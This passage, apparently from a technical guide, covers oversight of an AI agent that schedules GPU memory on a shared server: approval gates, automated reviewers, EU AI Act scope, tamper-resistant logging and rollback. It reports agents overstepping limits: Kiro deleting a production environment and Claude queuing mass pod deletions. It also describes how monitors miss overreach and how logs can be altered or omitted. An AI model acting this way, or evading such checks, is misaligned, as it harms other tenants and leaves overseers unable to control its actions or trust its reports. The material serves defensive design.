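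Even one approval request each working morning would cost $30 a month. In two of the three earlier examples, the agent saved only $7 a month, so the approvals would cost more than it saved.

### How closely people read the requests

These calculations assume that two minutes of review produces a real decision. Figures from Claude Code suggest that it often doesn't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the percentage alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

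A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated classifier, a language model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

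Attention also fell as the sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The study probably overstates the problem for a shared server. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, whereas Team A's owner would be deciding about Team A's service. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the study. Still, an approver who gets 72 requests a day would be more like the testers than like someone who gets one a week.

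What people are asked to approve also seems to affect how closely they review it. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users may reject some plans because of taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that they read plans and form opinions about them. This favours asking Team A's owner to approve next week's schedule rather than each load.

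People also ask for fewer approval prompts as they gain experience. The technology news site The Decoder reports Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for a needless hold on GPU memory, which someone can release at any time, but not for a restart of Team A's program, because by the time someone steps in, the restart has already cut off the requests in progress.

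### The AWS outage of December 2025

A disputed incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, involved a change that would normally have needed a second person's approval. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that, according to four people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times, engineers let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, carry out changes in mid-December. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and the service was down for 13 hours. AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and these engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

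The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called both outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejects this account. In its published reply, the company blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same could happen with any developer tool or with a manual action. The interruption affected one service, a tool for viewing cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting.

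The two sides disagree most about the second outage. In its published reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports a narrower denial, which says only that the second incident didn't affect any customer-facing service.

Both sides of the dispute over the December outage accept that the AI agent Kiro was involved and that an engineer had too much access. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. But when a tool asks its own user for permission, that user already wants the task done, so their approval can't replace a second person's review. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training. Peer review would catch hasty actions by either an engineer or an agent, so Amazon's decision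 to require it doesn't show which was to blame.

The two-team server should have its approval gate in the gateway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that prevents the action. An operator can test whether the gate prevents actions by submitting a harmless request, rejecting it and checking that nothing on the server changed. The test should use an engineer's account as well as the agent's.

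### Asking less often

The simplest way to reduce requests is to approve a schedule or a budget in advance. For example, Team A's owner might agree on Thursday to let Team B's model take 70 GB for an hour on any morning next week when the chance of a burst is above 80%. That is at most 350 GB-hours. A five-minute weekly review costs $15 a month, half as much as daily approval, and lets the owner read the whole plan at once.

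The approval may stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. For example, Team A may announce a product launch on Monday, after the owner has agreed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about permissions that a system checks only at startup, because an attacker can use an old "allow" decision for something nobody would approve now. The gateway should check every load against the schedule and the current readings, and the schedule should expire at the end of the week. The owner also needs a way to withdraw it at once.

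With a veto period, the agent announces a load, and the gateway carries it out ten minutes later unless someone objects. Including the startup delay, the agent must forecast demand 13 minutes ahead, which is at least a predictable interval. But the load also goes ahead if the approver is asleep or never received the message. A veto period therefore suits actions that people can easily reverse, such as evicting an idle model. The gateway should start the ten minutes only after the messaging system confirms delivery.

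If nobody answers a request to do something that harms another tenant, the agent should treat the request as refused. On the example server, a missed load usually costs only one $10 cold start. The table lets the agent release its own holds without approval, because an unanswered request to release memory could keep a job waiting all night.

If requests are refused by default, an agent may keep asking until someone gives in. Claude Code returns control to the user after its classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. On the server, one refusal should block the same load until the next day unless a person reopens the request.

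### A second automated reviewer

A program can also review the requests. It adds little delay, and its reviews don't get worse over a shift, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

He and Yu built Semantic Quorum Assurance (SQA) to reduce that risk. The agent submits a contract that describes the proposed change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as "at least one usable backup exists". The agent also attaches the readings and reasoning behind the proposal. SQA sends all of this to a panel of two, four or seven language models, with larger panels for more dangerous changes. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can read the system's state but can't change it. Each model votes, and SQA gives more weight to those that have been reliable before. Some roles can veto a change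 alone. A separate gate checks the signed votes before it lets anything run.

He and Yu tested SQA on invented changes to Kubernetes, databases and access permissions:

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model checks its own work | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| SQA's mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

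The unsafe rates come from 120 scenarios, each run five times, so SQA approved about 2 of 600 unsafe changes and the self-checking model approved about 111. SQA's median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes to 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, which hardly matters for a model that takes 160 seconds to start.

Asking the same model several times didn't help. The comparison with SQA isn't quite fair, because the panel of copies used a small, fast model while SQA's panel included stronger ones. He and Yu also removed the variety of models and roles from SQA itself, and the rate of unsafe approvals rose to 6.9%. When they simulated reviewers whose mistakes always coincided, the rate was 8.4%.

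These results come from scenarios that He and Yu generated from templates and labelled themselves. They left out ambiguous cases, though real requests are often ambiguous. They also didn't test people, so the study can't show that a panel of models judges better than Team A's owner.

Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Code's classifier on real actions, with weaker results. The classifier missed 17% of 52 cases in which Anthropic's agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

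The classifier also prevented a serious loss during a long session inside Anthropic. Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, but the classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

SQA shows the reviewer the agent's explanation as part of the evidence. Anthropic's design removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Anthropic found that restoring this text and the tools' output made the classifier worse at catching overreach. On a shared server, where tenants can write persuasive job names, it is safer to show the reviewer the proposed change and the gateway's own readings.

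Dangerous commands can get through even with a second reviewer. Willison, an independent software developer, notes that the classifier in Anthropic's study allowed 11% of them. Adding the human testers would hardly have helped, since they refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed. Together, the classifier and testers would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which is consistent with its figures if those reviews are rare enough to get full attention.

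An automated reviewer can't consent for a tenant. It can check that a load leaves Team A 78 GB of cache, but only Team A can decide whether to accept that. Its best use is to reject faulty requests before they reach a person.

### What law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the law most likely to come up, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and must stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. Its only rule requiring confirmation by two people concerns biometric identification.

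None of this would apply to a GPU scheduler unless it counted as high-risk. The law firm Baker McKenzie says an AI system can be high-risk if it is, or is part of, a product covered by EU safety law, or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The closest listed use is critical infrastructure, which includes digital infrastructure.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

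- The system is meant to be a safety component, which directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
- It is used to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- The organisation that uses it has been designated a critical entity under a separate EU directive.

The agent on the two-team server does not meet the first condition, because it decides how to use memory and does not protect anything from physical damage. The draft excludes systems that only optimise performance or cost, such as those that predict network load. A large cloud provider's scheduler would normally fall outside the category too, even if the provider were a critical entity.

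A possible exception involves fire alarms. The draft treats a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, along with systems that control or supervise another system's safety function. If a critical entity ran such an alarm on the shared GPUs, an agent with the power to evict it might come within the Act. Keeping the alarm on separate hardware avoids both the legal question and the danger that the agent will evict it.

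The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Arthur Cox gives the new date as 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) states that the guidelines will not be binding even when final, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

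The Act's logging rules also apply only to high-risk systems. These systems must record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Neither requirement applies to an ordinary GPU scheduler.

Government guidance covers far more systems but isn't binding in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners jointly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. For repetitive work, they suggest considering other solutions that may carry less risk. A timer that loads Team B's model every morning is one such solution.

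The agencies want a person to approve any action that is high-impact or hard to reverse. TechInformed lists their examples as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Restarting Team A's program is close to a system reset. The agencies also advise logging prompts, tool calls, the agent's memory, reasoning and decisions, and every change of identity or privilege, in addition to inputs and outputs. They recommend several independent monitoring systems so that an operator can compare the agent's reports with other records.

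In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. In August, after the waiting-list incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to review, approve and monitor what their agents do. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes separate advice that government agencies put human oversight and operational safeguards in place.

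An organisation that followed all this advice could still let the agent load listed models into free memory without a person's approval, but it would struggle to justify letting the agent restart another team's production model without one.

### The request to Team A's owner

The 08:45 load breaks two limits that protect Team A, so the request goes to Team A's owner. The gateway should fill in a form like this from its own readings, so that the owner sees the restart as well as the load:

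| Item | What the request says |
|---|---|
| Change | Restart Team A's model with 0.68 of each GPU instead of 0.9, then load Team B's model on the same four GPUs |
| Interruption | Team A has no service for about 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Capacity afterwards | About 58 requests of 4,096 tokens instead of 110. Team A's recent morning peak is 90, so 32 would queue |
| Limit affected | Team A's cache falls to 78 GB, below the guaranteed 100 GB |
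| Getting the memory back | Needs a second restart, with another 2 minutes 40 seconds without service |
| Benefit | Five people on Team B avoid a wait of about 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Chance of a burst | 50%: it came on 10 of the last 20 comparable mornings |
| Cost and benefit | Costs $6.63, including $4 to Team A but not the second restart. Prevents an expected loss of $5 |
| Alternative | Use the other four GPUs if a batch job ends and leaves 20 GB free on each |
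| Age of the readings | One minute |
| Answer needed by | 08:54. No answer means no load |

Two restarts have to finish before 09:00, and Team A's program must restart before Team B's model can load. Each restart takes about 160 seconds, so together they need 5 minutes 20 seconds, and an approval after 08:54 would come too late. That leaves the owner nine minutes to answer, less than the 12 that He and Yu assume is typical, so the agent should have asked the afternoon before.

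The owner needs to be able to approve this load once, refuse it, or approve it with a change, such as a lower limit on how long Team B can keep the memory. An "always allow" button would defeat the purpose of the gate. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

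With these figures, the owner should refuse, because 50% is below the earlier threshold of 66% and the second restart raises that threshold. If the burst comes anyway and the other four GPUs have room, five people on Team B wait less than three minutes for their model to load.

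## Logging and monitoring the agent's actions

If Team A's owner refuses the 08:45 request, the agent may still find room for Team B's model on the other four GPUs, which may delay someone's batch job. That person will ask why, so the log should record what memory the agent held and for whom, what forecast it relied on, who authorized it, whose jobs it delayed, and whether the expected work came.

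### One record

Suppose a batch job ends at 08:48 and leaves 20 GB free on each of its four GPUs. Team A's owner refuses the request at 08:50, and the agent loads Team B's model into the free memory instead. The record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Number 412, 08:45 |
| Data read | Memory on all eight GPUs and Team A's load, 60 requests running (both one minute old). Team B's bursts on 20 comparable mornings (up to yesterday) |
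| Forecast | 50% chance of a burst at 09:00, range 30–70% |
| Agent's stated reason | "Team B usually starts at 09:00, and Team A is quiet" |
| Proposed action | Restart Team A's model with 0.68 of each GPU, then load Team B's model on GPUs 0–3 |
| Limit checks | Cap on holds: passed. Team A's minimum cache: failed, 78 GB against 100 GB. Restart of Team A's program: not permitted |
| Approver | Team A's owner, who refused at 08:50 |
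| Executed action | Load Team B's model on GPUs 4–7 at 08:50 with 0.25 of each GPU |
| Checks on that action | 80 GB against a cap of 140 GB, listed model, free memory: passed, no approval needed |
| Lease end | 09:10 |
| Memory in use before | 72 GB on each of GPUs 0–3, 60 GB on each of GPUs 4–7 |
| Memory in use after | 72 GB on each of GPUs 0–3, 80 GB on each of GPUs 4–7 |
| Later demand | First request at 09:01, five at once by 09:02. No batch job waited |

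The forecast needs a range because it is based on only 20 mornings. Bursts occurred on 10 of them, which gives an estimate of 50% with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 70%. Taking Team A's memory is worthwhile only if the chance of a burst is above 66%, and we can't tell from this forecast whether it is. Using free memory is worthwhile above 26%, so loading onto GPUs 4–7 was reasonable even at the bottom of the range.

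The approver's log entry has to specify the exact action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example of an agent that emails a document after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The permissions server has no approval naming that recipient and that file, so the click doesn't prove that anyone approved that email. On the GPU server, an approval should likewise name the model, the GPUs, the memory shares and the times.

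The gateway writes a log entry before it acts and later appends the results under the same number, leaving the original entry unchanged. It shouldn't act if it can't write the entry, so a full disk would block every load, but the only harm would be some cold starts.

### Why the agent's reason is only a claim

The reason stated in the record above, that Team A was quiet, doesn't match the data. Team A had 60 requests running, more than the 58 it would have had room for after the restart. Nobody could notice the mismatch if the log held only the reason. The gateway should therefore save the readings it gave the agent, since the live values change within seconds.

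Agents can misread a system. In 2025 tests by Yang and colleagues, agents that worked through code or commands completed only 40–80% of simple monitoring tasks, such as finding out whether a machine was running. Those models are now old, but checking an agent's reading of the system takes so little effort that it is still worth doing.

People and programs reading a log also tend to give an agent's words too much weight. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models read records of coding agents' work and cite evidence for their conclusions. The models labelled too many of their citations as backed by something other than the agent's own words, overstating the share by 18 to 55 percentage points. Keeping the agent's reason in its own labelled field makes that mistake less likely.

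### Refusals and mornings without a load

A log that contains only completed loads makes the forecaster look better than it is. In an earlier example, an agent loaded Team B's model on 11 of 20 mornings, and bursts came on eight of them. In a log of those loads, 73% of the forecasts would be right. The log would omit the two bursts that the agent missed, because the agent didn't load the model on those mornings.

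Refused proposals are worth logging because they can reveal a problem with the agent. An agent that asks for Team A's memory every morning has a badly written goal or has read something that misleads it, even if the gateway blocks every attempt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rejected plans among the things developers should log.

Software can unintentionally leave refusals out of its logs. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply, and when the model sent several, it refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. For this reason or a similar one, the records of 19 of 28 runs were missing tool calls, and nothing in those records showed a gap.

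Recording everything is cheap. A decision every minute makes 1,440 entries a day, or about 3 MB at 2 KB each.

### Keeping the agent out of the log

If an agent can edit its log, it can hide a mistake, and so can an attacker who takes over the agent. The agent's account should not have permission to write to the log or delete from it. The gateway should write the log and send each entry to a machine that the agent can't reach. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a system called Omega, where software outside the agent keeps an append-only log of the agent's actions and every policy decision.

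Many logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. The chain does not detect entries that were false when written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one coding tool and made the tool omit a reply from its log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28. A chain also verifies when the last entries of a log are missing, a limitation *PerceptFence* (2026) notes in its own chain. To detect missing entries, the gateway can send the latest entry number and fingerprint to another machine every minute.

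Comparing the agent's log with a second, independent record detects alterations much better than reading the log alone. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the software running the agent wrote the log. They kept their own ledger of the messages between that software and the model, then compared it with the log. This caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The best language model that read the records without the ledger flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones. A human panel flagged 37% and 10%. The tests used coding tasks and alterations that the researchers made themselves, so the rates may differ on a GPU server.

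Zhao gives a short proof that the second record is necessary. If only the audited party writes a log and that party can omit entries, an omitted forbidden action leaves the log unchanged, so the log can't confirm that no such action took place. The gateway's log has the same limitation because it can't show loads that bypass the gateway.

### Matching the log with the cluster and the GPUs

Kubernetes can provide the second record, because it can log the account, object and result of every request to its interface. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, it logs nothing until an administrator supplies a policy file. At the "Metadata" level, the log would show that the gateway started a program at 08:50 but not how much memory the program requested. The "RequestResponse" level keeps the full request and the resulting object. An administrator needs both the request and the object, because Kubernetes'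 *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* says that the log keeps the request as it was before admission rules and default settings changed it.

The measurements come from NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, a tool that publishes the used and free memory on each GPU. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* lists optional settings that add the name, identifier and labels of the Kubernetes pod using the GPU. The operator can then join all three records:

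1. The gateway gives each decision a number, here 412.
2. It puts the number in a label on the program it starts, so the number appears in the cluster's log of that request.
3. The exporter copies the label onto its memory readings for GPUs 4–7.

The gateway has to set the label itself. Kubernetes warns against trusting the name a client program gives itself in the log, and a label chosen by the agent would be no more trustworthy. The cluster's log will attribute the action to the gateway's account, so the decision number is the only way to trace it to the agent and the approver.

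An automatic check should compare the gateway's log with the cluster's in both directions. A load that appears only in the gateway's log may have failed. A program in the cluster's log without a decision number bypassed the gateway. Memory in use with no matching record in either log suggests that someone started a program directly on the machine. Loading Team B's model also sends 17.5 GB to each of four GPUs, and Google Cloud documents a metric for the data each GPU receives over its link to the processor. A jump of that size with no matching record is worth investigating.

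Sometimes the records disagree because one is incomplete. When Kubernetes sends its log to another machine, it buffers events by default and drops some if the buffer overflows, so the operator should watch Kubernetes' count of lost events. The GPU readings are also coarse. An older version of NVIDIA's documentation gives a default interval of 30 seconds, which yields about five readings during a 160-second load and perhaps none for a program that runs for 20 seconds. On GPUs 4–7, each reading covers both Team B's model and any batch job, so the operator has to compare readings from before and after the load to see how much memory the model took.

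An office server without Kubernetes can do much the same. The script from the earlier setup writes the decision log, Linux's audit service records the commands that the agent's account runs, and NVIDIA's command-line tool lists the programs on each GPU.

### Five figures to watch

Suppose the agent places five 70 GB holds on GPU memory in a week, and three of them serve requests. A faulty lease timer renews each hold until the hold has lasted an hour.

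| Figure | Formula | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Share of held memory used | GB-hours of holds that served requests ÷ all GB-hours held | 210 ÷ 350 = 60% |
| Share of forecast bursts that came | Forecast bursts that came ÷ bursts forecast | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
| Neighbours' slowdown | 95th-percentile time to first token during holds ÷ the same figure at the same hours without holds | 0.9 s ÷ 0.6 s = 1.5 |
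| Loads per hour | Loads started, including failed ones ÷ hours | 1 in the busiest hour |
| Renewals per lease | Renewals ÷ leases granted | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 |

The share of held memory used depends on the leases as well as the forecasts. With a working timer, the two unused holds would end after 20 minutes, and the share would rise to 82% (210 ÷ 257) even though the agent's predictions were no better. The share of forecast bursts that arrived would still be 60%, so an operator needs both measures. The stricter count from earlier, which includes only the time after the first request, gives 45% if each burst came 15 minutes into the hold.

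vLLM's *Metrics* covers most of the data needed to measure the neighbours' slowdown, including queueing time, time to first token and the number of cancelled requests for each model. vLLM counts how many requests fall into each band of waiting times. To get a monthly percentile, the operator should add up these counts, because averaging daily percentiles gives a quiet day as much weight as a busy one. A ratio of 1.5 doesn't prove that the hold caused the slowdown, since the agent places holds on mornings it predicts will be busy. Randomly skipping some holds, as suggested earlier, would give a fairer comparison. For batch jobs, the equivalent measure is the wait between submission and start.

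One test request every 20 minutes can keep a model in memory all day, because the lease timer checks only whether there were any requests. Over eight hours, this produces 23 renewals on a single lease, a pattern that is visible in a log of renewals. Logging the number of requests per renewal would also show how little work the model did.

### Where to set an alert

An alert that goes off easily catches problems early but often interrupts someone for nothing. Suppose the agent makes one hold every working morning and normally 60% of its holds prove useful. An operator could set the alert to go off after a certain number of unused holds in a row. The table gives average waits, assuming that one morning's result doesn't affect the next:

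| Unused holds in a row | Mornings between false alarms | Mornings to notice that useful holds have fallen to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 161 | 17 |

An alert after three unused holds gives about ten false alarms a year, while an alert after five gives only one or two. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to check at $45 an hour, the slower alert saves about $63 a year. It detects a real decline ten mornings later, which wastes about three more holds, or $8. The slower alert is better for memory that was free anyway.

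Harm to another tenant calls for a faster alert, but a fast alert can misfire when traffic is light. If Team A has only ten requests running at 03:00, one slow answer is 10% of its traffic. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to alerts on service targets, warns that alerts can be too sensitive in quiet periods. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* recommends tracking how fast a service uses up its "error budget", the number of failures its target allows. If Team A handles 10,000 requests a month and 1% may be slow, its monthly budget is 100 slow requests. If 32 requests queue too long in one morning, they use almost a third of that budget, and the operator should be alerted that morning.

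Some alerts need no such compromise, because one occurrence is enough reason to call someone. The limits allow one load every 20 minutes, so a fourth load within an hour means that a limit has failed. A gap in the log's numbering or a program without a decision number also justifies a call.

### What tenants can see and dispute

A complete log is of little use to a tenant who can't read it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. They found that 37 clearly described monitoring or activity records, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. One person did most of the classifying, and the systems may have controls that the documents don't mention.

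Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected person may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. For the 08:50 load, a page open to every tenant could show:

- **Hold:** number 412, 80 GB on GPUs 4–7 for Team B, until 09:10
- **Authority:** standing rule for listed models in free memory
- **Responsible:** the operator on call, with a link for objections

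The gateway can also attach the relevant log entry to a job that started late, so the job's owner doesn't have to search for it. Omega similarly returns results to users together with the log entries behind them. The public page should leave out the contents of requests and messages. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain personal data and access credentials, which makes it a target for attackers.

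An objection should go to someone responsible for both teams, and neither the agent nor Team B should be able to close it. For example, Team A might complain that hold 412 slowed its service at 09:00. vLLM publishes the memory share each copy started with. If Team A's copy still shows 0.9 and GPUs 0–3 show 72 GB before and after the load, the hold didn't shrink Team A's cache, and something else slowed the service.

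If the readings for that hour are missing, Zhao treats the complaint as undecidable and the lost record as a separate fault. The operator was responsible for keeping the record, so it should give Team A the benefit of the doubt. Crediting the team for an hour of 80 GB would cost $3.

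## Undoing what the agent did

Crediting Team A for a lost hour doesn't return its GPU memory. Someone has to undo the agent's hold, and how much they can undo depends on what the agent did.

An effect is reversible if a later action fully restores the earlier state, as when someone unloads a model that nobody has used. Other effects need a compensating action, which repairs the damage without erasing it. Reloading an evicted model brings its service back, but its users have already waited. Refused requests, unsaved work and spent money are gone for good. The earlier list of actions divides like this:

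| Action | Reversed in seconds | Repaired more slowly | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load weights into free memory | Unload the model | Nothing | Time of any job that waited for the memory |
| Hold memory | Release the hold | Nothing | The same |
| Add a replica | Unload it once its last answers finish | Nothing | The same |
| Shrink another model's cache | Nothing | Restart that model with its old share | Service during both restarts |
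| Evict a model | Nothing | Reload it, at a full startup delay | Requests refused in the meantime |
| Stop a batch job | Nothing | Restart it from its last saved state | Work since that save |
| Rent a machine | Return it | Nothing | The rent already due |

Renting was last on the earlier list because it lets the agent act beyond the server, but it is easier to undo than shrinking a cache. Stopping a job loses the work done since its last save. If a job on four GPUs saves every 30 minutes, that is 15 minutes of work on average, or one GPU-hour, which costs $3 at the earlier price.

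### The order of a rollback

1. Stop new actions. The gateway refuses all the agent's requests and cancels approved loads that haven't started. Otherwise the agent may reload a model as soon as someone unloads it.
2. Hand over to the fallback controller, a simple rule or fixed allocation that runs the server without the agent.
3. Release unused holds, a few at a time. A model that is answering requests stays loaded, even if loading it was a mistake.
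4. Restore displaced work by priority. Models with people waiting come first, then batch jobs with deadlines, then other jobs. An evicted model that nobody is asking for can wait for its next request.
5. Compare the server with the state that the log recorded before the agent acted.

On the two-team server, the fallback controller is a fixed allocation. Team A's model has 0.9 of GPUs 0–3, batch jobs have GPUs 4–7, and Team B's model starts when its first request arrives, if there is room. This needs no forecast or language model, so it still works if the agent's model provider has an outage. At the 50% chance of a burst used earlier, running without the agent costs about $5 a morning in cold starts, so switching it back on isn't urgent.

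Before undoing anything, the gateway has to find out what happened, because a command can succeed even if its reply never arrives. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this fault in 2,880 pairs of runs, with and without it. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the reply went missing, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that simply retried repeated the action in 53% of runs, for example by charging a customer twice. The main study used two small language models, but the same gap appeared with commercial ones.

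The duplicates disappeared when the receiving system recognised a repeated request by its key. The gateway's decision number can serve as that key. If decision 412 arrives again after the gateway has carried it out, the gateway returns the earlier result instead of starting a second copy of Team B's model in another 80 GB of memory.

### Why releasing everything at once can cause a second failure

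When many holds end together, the freed memory lets every displaced model start reloading at once, and the reloads compete for the same storage and network.

Google Cloud had a failure of this kind in June 2025, after a faulty change crashed a program that checks requests. Engineers switched off the faulty part, and most regions recovered within two hours. But in one large region, the restarting programs all queried the same database and overloaded it, Cyber Security News reports. The programs lacked randomised backoff, in which each one waits a random time before retrying and waits longer after each failure. Google had to slow the restarts.

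In October 2025, a database fault in Amazon's cloud set off a second, longer failure. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*, the fault ended at 2:40 in the morning, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 in the afternoon. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that the system managing Amazon's servers keeps a lease on each one, and these leases had begun to expire during the fault. The system then queued renewals faster than it could complete them. According to Resiliency Architect, renewals that timed out went back into the queue, which kept the system overloaded until engineers limited the incoming work.

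Both cases involved ordinary cloud software, but loading models can fail in the same way. Suppose ten models of 140 GB share storage that delivers 10 GB a second. One model alone reads its weights in 14 seconds. All ten together need 140 seconds, and if the software gives up on any load after 120 seconds and starts again, none of them ever finishes. A limit on simultaneous loads prevents this:

loads at once = storage speed × time allowed per load ÷ model size

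With 60 seconds allowed, the limit is 10 × 60 ÷ 140, which rounds down to four models at a time. The last model still isn't ready until 140 seconds have passed, but the first four are ready after 56.

The agent shouldn't manage this kind of recovery itself. *SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) tested three agents on faults that included overloads that continue after their cause has gone. In one, requests timed out after 50 milliseconds and the software retried them up to 30 times, so a brief shortage of processing power caused a surge of retries. The agents usually found the bad retry settings, but none identified both the settings and the shortage that interacted with them.

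The two-team server has too few models for a storm, but the order of release still matters. Team A's program needs 72 GB free on each of its GPUs to restart at its full share. If a waiting batch job takes the memory Team B's model releases, Team A's program can't start at all. So the gateway has to keep GPUs 0–3 closed to other work until Team A's program has restarted.

### When the earlier state no longer fits

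A recorded configuration suited the demand at the time it was recorded. If Team B's burst arrives ten minutes late, just as the operator begins the rollback, restoring the earlier state would unload a model that people are now using and interrupt Team A a second time.

Even without a late burst, Team A may be better off keeping its smaller cache than restarting the server to restore it. Suppose 90 people each have one request open, and the server can run 58 of them, so 32 wait. A restart makes all 90 wait for 160 seconds, or 14,400 seconds of waiting in total. Without a restart, waiting grows by 32 seconds every second, so it takes 450 seconds, or seven and a half minutes, to reach the same total. The restart reduces total waiting only if the busy period will last longer than that. If it will end sooner, the operator should wait and restore the cache in a quiet hour.

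Permissions, limits and the list of approved models don't depend on demand, so if the agent or anyone else changed them without authority, they should be restored exactly as they were.

### STRATUS: a change must not leave things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, turn undoing into a formal rule for agents that repair cloud systems. They call it transactional no-regression. It scores how bad the system's state is:

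severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinite severity. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent undoes the commands, starting with the last. In one example from the paper, a repair with a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

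Reading the system doesn't change its severity, a change that stays can't have raised it, and undoing a change returns it to its earlier value. The severity between repairs therefore never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each repair has a limited length. STRATUS supports the second assumption by refusing actions it can't undo or replacing them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

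In tests on 13 simulated cloud faults, STRATUS with GPT-4o, now an old model, repaired nine when it could undo failed attempts and retry. It repaired two with only one attempt per fault, and three when it could retry but not undo, because each new attempt started with the last one's failed changes still in place. The comparison is small, but it isolates the effect of undoing well.

In a later test, Clark and colleagues ran STRATUS with a newer model on 90 problems. It repaired 78.5%, the highest rate of any agent they tried, which they credit to its ability to undo and retry. But when they added brief, unrelated disturbances, its rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76%. Such disturbances happen all day on a shared server. STRATUS's rate may have fallen partly because a before-and-after score doesn't show whether the agent or another tenant caused a change, though Clark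 and colleagues didn't test that.

Applied to the 08:45 load, the rule would miss most of the harm:

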